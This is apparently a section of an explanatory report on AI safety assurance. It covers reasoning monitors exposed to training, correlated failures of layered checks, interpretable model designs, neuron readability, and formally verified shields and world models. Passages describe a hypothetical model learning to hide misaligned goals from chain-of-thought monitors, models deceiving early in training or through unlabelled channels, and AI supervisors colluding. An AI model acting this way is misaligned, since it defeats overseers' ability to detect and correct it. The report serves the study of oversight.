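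Developers also have to make sure the inspection tools they reserve stay out of training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed the written reasoning of Claude models, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, to the training signal. The error went unnoticed for a long time, and an earlier one had already exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning.

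A later test may not reveal the damage. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* considers a hypothetical case based on a similar accident at OpenAI, where the affected grader scored 1.5% of one model's training attempts. Suppose that in one in 1,000 of those attempts, the model mentioned a misaligned goal and received a lower reward. The model might then learn from 0.0015% of its training attempts to stop mentioning such goals, while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. A general score for how easy the reasoning is to monitor would hardly change. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they consider this scenario unlikely.

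### Layered checks and shared failures

Since no single check is reliable enough, developers combine several, an approach known as defence in depth. If two checks each miss a fraction *p* of flaws, and their misses have correlation ρ, then

P(both miss) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

For two checks that each miss 10%:

| Correlation | Flaws that both checks miss | Share of the first check's misses that the second also misses |
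|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 (always fail together) | 10% | 100% |

The last column matters most when developers train against the first check. If training removes the flaws that this check detects and leaves the others, only flaws that the first check missed remain for the second. At a correlation of 0.5, the second check would miss 55% of them, although a developer who had measured it on a broader set of flaws would expect it to miss 10%.

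Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point with ten methods that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion, but if they are perfectly correlated, it is still 10%. To judge which case is closer to reality, they rated seven alignment methods against seven conditions that could make a method fail.

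They found that the methods easiest to add to current training share most of their failure conditions. These are reinforcement learning from human feedback, the same technique with AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three could fail if:

- capabilities advance too far or too suddenly
- models become deceptive early in training
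- narrow fine-tuning causes broad misbehaviour
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing one
- good behaviour in training generalises dangerously

The two methods that use AI supervisors could also fail if AI systems collude. Combining any of these three methods may therefore provide much less protection than their separate success rates suggest.

Representation engineering, which finds concepts in a model's activations and changes them, has only two of the seven weaknesses, early deception and dangerous generalisation. Dung and Mai see promise in combining it with debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. They expect debate to expose early deception, so the only weakness the two methods clearly share is dangerous generalisation, which affects six of the seven methods.

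Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Their ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and counting shared conditions does not show how likely each condition is. Their table lists deception and collusion as no problem for iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into parts for AI systems, but they write in the text that both may occur. They rate representation engineering favourably, but warn that combining it with training may teach models to deceive more effectively.

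## Models built to be interpretable

Training a network against a detector can remove the sign of a flaw without fixing it, because the detector is separate from the computation it monitors. Developers can instead constrain the network before or during training so that people can read its computation.

### The argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that developers in fields such as healthcare and criminal justice should use models that people can understand directly, and that explaining an opaque model afterwards mostly perpetuates bad practice. A simple explanation that matched the opaque model on every input could replace the model. If the explanation doesn't match, someone relying on it usually can't tell where it is wrong.

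*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) doubts that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box, a term it also applies to proprietary models. During the 2018 California wildfires, for instance, Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model. The paper adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model, so the lack of a good interpretable model in a field is weak evidence that none is possible.

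The usual objection to interpretable models is that they are less accurate. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this is often true of models that make every prediction from a fixed list of concepts, since the list may omit something the task needs. Language poses another difficulty. A loan model may have a dozen named inputs, and a short rule may predict repayment about as well as a large network, but nobody knows a short rule for continuing arbitrary text. If none exists, Rudin's argument is a reason to keep language models out of high-stakes decisions, but it does not provide a way to make them interpretable.

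### Predicting from named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first scores a list of concepts that people have chosen, then predicts the answer from those scores alone:

input *x* → concept scores *c* → prediction *y*

A model that grades knee X-rays might score bone spurs and joint narrowing, then add the scores with fixed weights to get a severity grade. A doctor can see how each score contributed to the grade, correct a wrong score, and watch the grade change. Training the model requires labels for concepts such as bone spurs as well as for the final grade.

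No fixed list of concepts covers everything in a text, so concept-based models that generate text or images add an unlabelled channel for the remaining information. An extra term in the training objective discourages overlap between this channel and the labelled concepts. The labelled concepts explain less of a prediction the more it depends on the unlabelled channel.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, used this design for Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. They extracted tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained an annotator that labelled over a trillion tokens. The concept module sits just before the model's last step, which scores every possible token. In simplified form, the score of token *y* is

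Σ_*k* *c_k* (*e_k* · *W_y*) + *u* · *W_y*

where *c_k* is the strength of concept *k*, *e_k* is its direction, *u* is everything without a label, and *W_y* holds the last step's weights for that token. If "aspirin" scores 6, the sum might show that 4 came from a concept for medicines, 1.5 from one for pain and 0.5 from the unlabelled part. These contributions add up exactly, and an operator can lower *c_k* to suppress a concept without retraining.

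Adding a concept module appears to reduce performance only slightly. Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the module over a thousandfold range of computation, and found that the reduction did not grow with scale. In the larger models, the concept scores were more accurate and accounted for more of each prediction. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The matched runs are better evidence than this comparison, because Steerling-8B differs from the other open models in more than the concept module.

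The module makes up 4% of the parameters in Steerling-8B, but a much larger share in small models. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) compares several concept-based language models that use 623 concepts and have 4.9 to 9.8 million parameters, while the same network without concepts has 4.2 million. Even Steerling-8B is small compared with the largest open models, which have trillions of parameters.

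However, the exact sum covers only the last step. Ordinary transformer layers, which hold most of the parameters, determine how active each concept is. An inspector could learn that a concept for reassurance raised the score of the word "safe" without learning why the model was reassuring the user.

### Constraining the activations

Developers can also build a dictionary of features into the network without labelling any concepts. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* describes codebook features, a method that represents each hidden state as a combination of a few vectors from a learned list. The network and the list are trained together to predict text and reconstruct the hidden states. Later layers receive only these combinations, whereas a sparse autoencoder trained on a finished model leaves a residual that the model still uses. People still have to work out what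 each codebook vector means.

An earlier method changed the function that produces each neuron's activation. If *u* is the list of inputs to a layer's neurons, the softmax linear unit (SoLU) computes

SoLU(*u*) = *u* × softmax(*u*)

entry by entry, where softmax turns the list into positive shares that add up to 1. Three neurons with inputs 4, 1 and 1 get activations of about 3.6, 0.05 and 0.05, so the strongest neuron's lead grows from 4:1 to 80:1. This competition increased the number of neurons that respond to a single concept. But as Barez and colleagues explain, the weak activations still mixed many concepts, and a later step that rescales activations to a standard size could amplify them again. The constraint had moved part of the problem to a place where it did not apply.

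Attention-sparse training limits how many tokens each attention head draws on. One team applied it to an already trained language model, and performance stayed close to the original. The resulting circuit graphs were easier to analyse because they had fewer intermediate components.

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks change the network's basic operations. In an ordinary network, each connection multiplies a number by a weight, and each neuron applies a fixed function to the total. In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, each connection has its own learned curve ψ, and each unit only adds:

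*y* = ψ₁(*v*₁) + ψ₂(*v*₂) + …

Such a network could multiply two positive numbers using two logarithm curves and then an exponential curve, since *ab* = e^(ln *a* + ln *b*). Anyone who plotted the three curves could recognise them and write down the formula. Researchers have used this approach to recover known equations in physics. These networks take more computation to train than ordinary ones, and Barez and colleagues find no convincing demonstration of them at the scale of a large language model. The method helps most when the task has a formula short enough to recognise.

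### Weight-sparse transformers

The most detailed evidence on what such constraints achieve comes from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), in which OpenAI researchers trained small transformers on Python code and removed most of the connections. After each training step, the algorithm kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. It gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places, which made it hard for the model to spread one concept across many neurons.

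To measure legibility, the researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a program looked for the smallest set of nodes (neurons or the channels through which layers exchange information) that kept the loss at 0.15 with every other node frozen at its average activation. A loss of 0.15 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.15, or about 86%, for the correct token. The size of the circuit is the number of nonzero weights connecting the remaining nodes, and the overall measure is the geometric mean of circuit sizes across tasks.

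By this measure, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (an ordinary model, whose weights are mostly nonzero) that predicted code about equally well. Disabling only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

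A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens, and a later head treats a high average as a sign of nesting. In effect, the circuit divides the number of open brackets by the number of tokens. Two open brackets give 0.2 in a list of 10 tokens but 0.02 in a list of 100, so the model should misclassify a long nested list as flat. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make it misclassify a flat list as nested. Reading the circuit led Gao and colleagues to test both kinds of input, and the model failed as predicted. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

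Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable capability. Better software could reduce the gap, but Gao and colleagues do not expect these sparse networks ever to be nearly as efficient as dense ones. Making a model of fixed size sparser also makes it worse at predicting code. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant makes it better at prediction and easier to interpret, but the team had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also accept that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

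The hand-written tasks cover only a small part of what even these models do. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A second intervention had a weaker effect. To save computation, they suggest training sparse counterparts on narrow topics such as deception or refusal. But inspectors would then be studying the sparse model in place of the deployed one, and would again have to show that the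 two work alike.

### Are ordinary networks already readable?

Several researchers now doubt that ordinary networks are as tangled as these designs assume. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay that Goodfire published in October 2026, Nick Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Another 7% or so of poles have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in the model it studied.

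Cammarata argues that researchers misread how neurons come to respond to several things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it combined unrelated concepts. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, an older image classifier whose last layer had almost no readable neurons, using later architectural improvements but the same size and training data. After retraining, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Engineers had made those improvements to help deep layers learn, so in this case the design made the neurons readable without an obvious loss of capability.

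The 90% figure is preliminary, and Cammarata says it depends on how much weight an analyst gives weak activations and what counts as one thing. Other studies use more specific measures. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control behaviour on a grammar task.

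*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through only a few of its blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the selected experts' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons, and a judge model used them to predict whether a passage would make a neuron fire or was random text. The judge was right 95% of the time, but most of its positive predictions could still be wrong for neurons that rarely fire. If a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000 and the judge is wrong 5% of the time in each direction, only about 2% of the passages it picks out would make the neuron fire.

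Anthropic's contribution, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), studies what neurons write rather than what makes them fire. A neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. A neuron could still have several uses in different contexts, so these findings do not confirm Cammarata's 90%.

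Their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tests whether neurons are useful for safety work. Steering behaviour with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons helped auditors find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Neurons were usually less accurate at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, as sparse autoencoder features had been.

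If these findings hold up, developers could study a deployed model directly, without a hundredfold increase in computation or training a replacement. But even if individual neurons are readable, a model may use a great many of them at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. The share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A complete account of how the largest model produced one token would have to cover all of those neurons and their interactions.

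The interactions may be harder to read than the neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that networks compress information in the residual stream, through which the neurons communicate, but not in the neurons. This could help reconcile the two lines of evidence, since OpenAI's circuit measure counts channels in the residual stream as well as neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe how such compression can give two readable components a strong connection that appears meaningful, even though the components are never active together on ordinary data. An inspector who deletes such connections gets a simpler diagram, but the deleted connections could matter if an unusual input activated both components at once.

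In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that early proponents of interpretability hoped to use it to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Average loss on ordinary text is a poor test of whether it can do this. When Tigges and colleagues set activations to zero, they could remove a mechanism that matters on one prompt in a million, and the average loss would hardly change.

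### What readability would guarantee

The bracket-counting circuit is among the best understood in any language model, and researchers learned from it that the model gets long lists wrong. A readable circuit helps an inspector find such a fault, but a guarantee needs a stated property and an argument that the property holds for every input it covers.

Even the quotation-mark circuit does not yet have such an argument. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9. Ablation showed that the other 32 made little difference on the task's examples. Guaranteeing that the model always closes a string correctly would require limiting the effect of those 32 connections, and of every other route to the output, on all possible programs.

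Weight sparsity might make this easier. Compact proofs gave weak bounds partly because many small, unexplained errors could all add up in the same direction. If a neuron has 2,048 inputs and each may contribute an unexplained error of up to 0.01, the worst-case total is about 20. If all but four of the input weights are exactly zero, the worst case is 0.04, because a zero weight contributes no error. The remaining weights may be larger, which would reduce the advantage, and errors could still build up across layers. Gao and colleagues tested their circuits experimentally and did not attempt a proof.

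Designing a model to be interpretable does remove one part of the post-hoc problem, because an inspector who reads the deployed network itself does not have to show that a replacement computes answers in the same way as the original. This benefit covers only the final step in Steerling-8B, but the whole network in a weight-sparse transformer. Sparsity may also reduce the number of rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues' results suggest that small networks with less spare capacity allow fewer of them, but no one has tested this for weight-sparse models.

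The coverage problem remains because Steerling-8B could deceive through its unlabelled channel or through a combination of harmless-looking concepts, even if no concept labelled as deception were active. A proof would also need an exact definition of deception, and making a network's components easier to read does not provide one.

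## Systems with a specification, a world model and a verifier

Even with a readable network, someone still has to state the safety property and prove it. *Guaranteed safe AI* is a family of proposals that starts with these two tasks and allows the network itself to stay opaque. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, build it from three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A *specification* states, in the model's terms, which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* is a procedure that produces or checks a proof or bound showing that the system meets the specification. The resulting guarantee has the form

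P_*M*(the system violates the specification) ≤ δ, for every world model *M* in a chosen set

Ideally, the public decides through deliberation how small δ has to be. The guarantee covers a set of models because nobody can put a probability on everything. An engineer may know that a sensor fails once in 10,000 readings but not how likely a passer-by is to take each possible action, so the engineer includes a model for each action. The models must cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where exact modelling is impractical, they should err towards allowing for too many possibilities.

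The AI system proposes an action, and the verifier uses the world model to work out how likely the action is to break the specification. If the probability is at most δ, the action goes ahead. Otherwise a simpler backup controller takes over, because switching the system off could be dangerous, for example in a self-driving car on the road. A monitor also compares events with the world model's predictions and switches to the backup if they disagree. Instead of checking each action, designers can verify a whole policy before deployment. They can also approve it for a fixed period, after which it must pass verification again or stop running.

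Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so nobody has to trust the system that made the proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a proof.

### A shield for a learned controller

A *shield* is a checker that sits between a controller and a machine and blocks any action it can't show to be safe. Suppose a neural network drives a shuttle towards a wall and chooses an acceleration every tenth of a second. The specification is that the shuttle never hits the wall. The world model is the laws of motion plus the assumption that the brakes can slow the shuttle by at least 4 m/s every second. At a speed of *v* m/s, the shuttle can therefore stop within *v*²/8 metres. The shield allows an action only if the shuttle will still have room to stop afterwards.

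At 10 m/s and 14 metres from the wall, the shield would judge three possible actions like this:

| Action for the next 0.1 seconds | Speed afterwards | Distance left | Distance needed to stop | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 10.2 m/s | 12.99 m | 13.01 m | blocks |
| Hold speed | 10 m/s | 13.00 m | 12.50 m | allows |
| Brake at 4 m/s² | 9.6 m/s | 13.02 m | 11.52 m | allows |

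Braking reduces the distance left and the distance needed by the same amount, so the margin stays at 1.5 metres. A shuttle that starts with room to stop therefore always has at least one safe action, and the shield can guarantee that the shuttle never hits the wall. The proof does not depend on the network, so it holds even if the network has a billion weights and any number of hidden flaws.

The proof depends on the brakes. If a wet floor reduces braking to 3 m/s², a shuttle that starts braking at 10 m/s with 12.5 metres left will hit the wall at 5 m/s. The guarantee also doesn't make the shuttle useful, since a shuttle that never moves satisfies the specification.

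### Bounds over many steps

For less predictable systems, a verifier may only be able to show that harm is unlikely at each step. If *p* is the bound for one step, the union bound for *N* steps is

P(harm at any step) ≤ *N* × *p*

With a bound of one in a million per step, the bound *N* × *p* over a million steps is 1, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. If the per-step bound holds whatever happened at earlier steps, a sharper calculation gives 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%, which is still too high to be reassuring. At ten decisions a second, the shuttle reaches a million steps in about 28 hours. With a bound of one in a billion per step, *N* × *p* is 0.1% over that period, but about 32% over a year of continuous operation.

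These probabilities apply to the world model. Suppose that over the whole run the model differs from reality by at most 1% in *total variation*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two give to any event. Then

real probability of harm ≤ proved probability + 1%

| Proved bound per step | Proved bound over a million steps | Bound in reality |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 100% | 100% |
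| 10⁻⁸ | 1% | 2% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.0001% | 1.0001% |

The proof in the last row is a thousand times stronger than the one in the row above, but the real bound is barely lower. Only a better world model would reduce that bound much further.

The 1% here covers the entire run, and small errors at each step add up. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a policy that provably meets its specification in a model that is wrong with probability at most ε per step. Over *n* steps, the policy meets the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. If ε is one in a million and the run lasts a million steps, this lower bound is about 37%.

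Logic alone cannot establish how accurate the model is, so engineers have to compare it with the world. If the model allows a range of behaviour, they can count how often observed behaviour falls outside it. By the rule of three, 300 independent runs with none outside the range put the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, provided that later runs resemble these. The guarantee therefore depends partly on testing, and a new controller may create situations that the earlier runs did not include.

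### How demanding each part can be

Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none, so assumptions stay implicit in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
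| Specification (0–7) | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: a tool that searches for failures using only inputs and outputs | 10: a proved bound on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" treats a verifier of level 8 or above as necessary for a strong guarantee. At level 8, testers know how much of the system's range of possible states they have not yet covered. Level 9 requires a proved bound on the probability of failure, but the proof can be too long for people to read. Designers can mix levels, for instance by using a rigorous model of a car's sensors and a weaker one of other drivers.

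The shuttle's short proof reaches level 10, but its specification is only at level 3. The guarantee is strong because the shuttle's world contains almost nothing.

### Stating what counts as harm

Hitting a wall is easy to define because it is a physical event. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder to define, because the harm depends on who reads the advice and what they do with it. Dalrymple and colleagues consider forbidding advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but verifying this would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. Measurable stand-ins for harm and specifications learned from human judgements can both fail under optimisation, just as proxy rewards do.

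One way to reduce this pressure is to require that a specification set a target the system can fully meet, such as a collision probability below one in a billion. Once the system meets the target, it gains nothing by lowering the probability further. An instruction to make collisions ever rarer would not qualify, because the system could never fully satisfy it.

Specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead of one component can also help. Nobody can formally define which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, so nobody can fully specify a correct image classifier, but engineers can specify that the car using it must not hit anyone. Dalrymple and colleagues also list narrow properties that could be useful soon, for example that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials, or that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain known pathogens.

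A software engineer commenting on Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* describes a limit of this approach. A program can carry a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions, which is a rule about its own behaviour. Proving that it never triggers an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet would require a description of every such server, bugs included. Many AI risks, like the database bug, concern a program's effects on everything outside it.

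Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour has fundamental limits. One argument is that when a system has to check the meaning of its own outputs, even simplified versions of the problem are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Steve Omohundro, a proponent of guaranteed safe AI, answers a similar argument about software by pointing out that engineers only need to verify programs they have designed for verification, not arbitrary ones. This answer works for a shield or an operating system but helps less with a trained network, because nobody designed its weights.

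### Modelling people and society

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that an accurate and readable model of human behaviour may be impossible, since such a model would itself be a general artificial intelligence. They propose listing what people might do, without predicting what they will do. The verifier must then show that the system is safe in every case.

Suppose a person may walk towards the shuttle at up to 2 m/s. The shuttle takes 2.5 seconds to stop from 10 m/s, and the person covers 5 metres in that time, so the shuttle needs 17.5 metres of clear space instead of 12.5. If people may run at 8 m/s, it needs 32.5 metres and will move very slowly through any busy area. The specification also has to change so that it forbids contact only while the shuttle is moving, because someone can walk into a stationary shuttle.

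This cautious approach suits physical machines, because people can move only so fast, but it is much less useful for a chatbot. Almost any informative answer could help some possible reader do harm, so if the world model allowed every reaction, the verifier would reject nearly every answer. For the verifier to approve more than a few answers, designers would have to specify which reactions are unlikely and provide evidence for that.

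*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that most serious AI threats are too complex to model. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, engineers would have to predict its effects on a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, which has about two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complex. Engineers would also need data on the body's starting state, and a multi-year project at Google had mapped only about a millionth of a human brain. Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* also argues that such proofs would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

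One commenter replied that nobody held the position Dickson was attacking, because a synthesiser that refuses a list of known pathogens only has to compare sequences. This defends the narrow proposal well. But Dalrymple and colleagues also describe an AI system that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set bound, and Dickson's objection fully applies to that system.

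Omohundro also argued that physicists already have a complete theory of everything that happens in ordinary life, and that each branch of engineering has formal models based on it. Another commenter replied that even an expert in that theory could not predict how water freezes under pressure without experiments, because engineers find their simplifications by observing the world. The dispute matters less than it may seem, because Dalrymple and colleagues agree that perfect physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, which also depends on what human cells contain.

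They have a more general reply to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. An AI system can be dangerous in the ways people fear most only if it can carry out elaborate plans reliably, which requires accurate prediction to be possible. However, those predictions might exist only inside an opaque network, whereas the strongest guarantees require a model that people can audit. One compromise is to train a network to estimate the probability of harm and use it as a guardrail, although its estimates would then need their own guarantee.

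Finally, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is an advantage because a regulator can challenge a written assumption about wet floors, although writing it down does not make it more accurate.

### What engineers have verified so far

Verifying a network directly is difficult because of the number of cases. A common type of unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Each case is easy to reason about because the unit follows a straight line, but *n* units give up to 2^*n* combinations. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford verified properties of small networks for preventing aircraft collisions, each with 300 such units. That allows about 10⁹⁰ combinations, most of which a verifier can rule out many at a time. One property was that when another aircraft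 is close and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn.

Language models are many millions of times larger. Properties like these also relate only inputs to outputs, so verifying a property about consequences, such as whether the aircraft miss each other, requires a world model as well. The compact proofs by Gross and colleagues cover transformers, but only tiny ones with a single layer.

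A *certificate*, a function of the system's state whose existence proves the property, can make the problem easier. One example is the shuttle's margin between the distance left and the distance needed. When nobody can write such a function by hand, engineers can train a second network to represent one and check that it meets the required conditions. Ammann's programme thesis *Safeguarded AI* (2026) describes this approach as promising for tasks such as showing that a neural controller keeps a power grid stable. Checking a certificate usually takes far less work than finding one, but the check still has to cover every relevant state.

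Engineers can also extract the algorithm from a network and verify the algorithm instead of the network. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a tool that turned a trained network into Python code. Researchers then proved that the code could add any numbers, not just those in the training set. Tegmark calls this a toy example. It shows that the method can work when the task has a short, exact algorithm, but most of what a language model does may not have one.

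Verification has gone further in conventional software. In 2009, researchers completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as specified. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years. Ammann cites a programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks on real systems, among them a helicopter with people on board.

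Dickson uses the landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars to show what such proofs leave out. Engineers used formal verification to show that certain bugs would not make the onboard software fail. The proofs did not cover the landing itself or the possibility of a faulty transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes only about 20% of the risk to software, so verifying the software could remove at most that share.

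Users also need a way to check that the machine they are using is the one the proof covers. Dickson notes that a buyer would have to inspect the circuits of a supposedly safe DNA synthesiser, and that someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect anything. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems. Possible solutions include secure hardware and cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing else about the system.

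### What AI-written proofs change

When Dickson and Omohundro debated in 2024, finding proofs was still slow and expensive. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to match a PhD mathematician at finding proofs by 2026. AI has since gone well beyond that. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic's Claude helped find the proof, which consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

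People certified the proof within a day, without first having to understand it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

- experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis
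- the code compiled without errors
- the theorem it proved was exactly that statement
- several independent checkers accepted the proof

The last check includes programs that come with a proof that they cannot accept a false proof. This matters because Lean has had a bug that affected its soundness, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes. A safety verifier could work the same way, with an untrusted AI searching for a proof and small, trusted programs checking it.

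Conventional software stands to gain the most. Writing the proof was a large part of the cost of a system like seL4, and engineers already knew roughly what the software should do. AI could make such proofs routine. David Dalrymple writes in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that proofs are much harder for a model in training to cheat on than ordinary tests, because a proof has to cover every case. A model could still exploit a mistake in the specification.

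Such mistakes are easy to make, even in mathematics. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), Xena examines 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code and finds that in about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed the checker could easily assume so. One paper contains a claimed answer to a question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries.

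The Riemann hypothesis had two advantages that most safety claims lack. Its statement is short, and experts had already put it into Mathlib, Lean's shared library. It is also purely mathematical, so nobody needed a world model. Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would help with proofs but argued that specification and modelling are harder. The events of 2026 fit that argument. Dickson also expected major help to come only with superintelligence, which now looks too pessimistic for software.

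Large neural networks are harder to verify than software. Many claims that a network never misbehaves may be false, and a better prover cannot prove a false claim. Even a true claim may have no proof of manageable length if the network is safe only because many small errors happen to cancel, as they did in the work on compact proofs. AI provers might find structure in those errors that people have missed, but nobody has shown this for a language model.

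### Whether high-reliability engineering carries over

Guaranteed safe AI takes its safety standard from aviation and nuclear power, and researchers disagree about whether those fields are a good guide. Joshua Achiam, who has led mission alignment at OpenAI, wrote in 2021 that rejecting other fields' safety practices was among the worst mistakes people worried about extinction had made. In 2022 he called for a written specification of AI behaviour, with hundreds of pages on specific applications and acceptable error rates.

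Byrnes, in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, replies from experience at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for a probe to the Sun. Those teams knew exactly what a component had to do and in what conditions. They could calculate its performance from the tolerances of its parts, and they tested both whether it passed and whether the measurements matched their calculations. The solar sensor worked on its first real attempt, although nobody could test it in the Sun's atmosphere beforehand.

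Byrnes thinks none of this is currently possible for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever a capable person can. Such a system could found and run a company like Amazon, but in 1994 nobody could have specified how to run a cloud computing business, because the business did not exist. A list of prohibitions doesn't solve the problem either, because a system that obeys only the letter of the list will find loopholes. If the system reliably obeys the spirit, one line telling it not to do bad things would work as well as 300 pages.

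Even so, Byrnes regards the engineers' practices as the bare minimum for any system that has to work the first time. He concludes that developers need an equivalent for AGI, probably one about its motives more than its actions, and that nobody has one yet.

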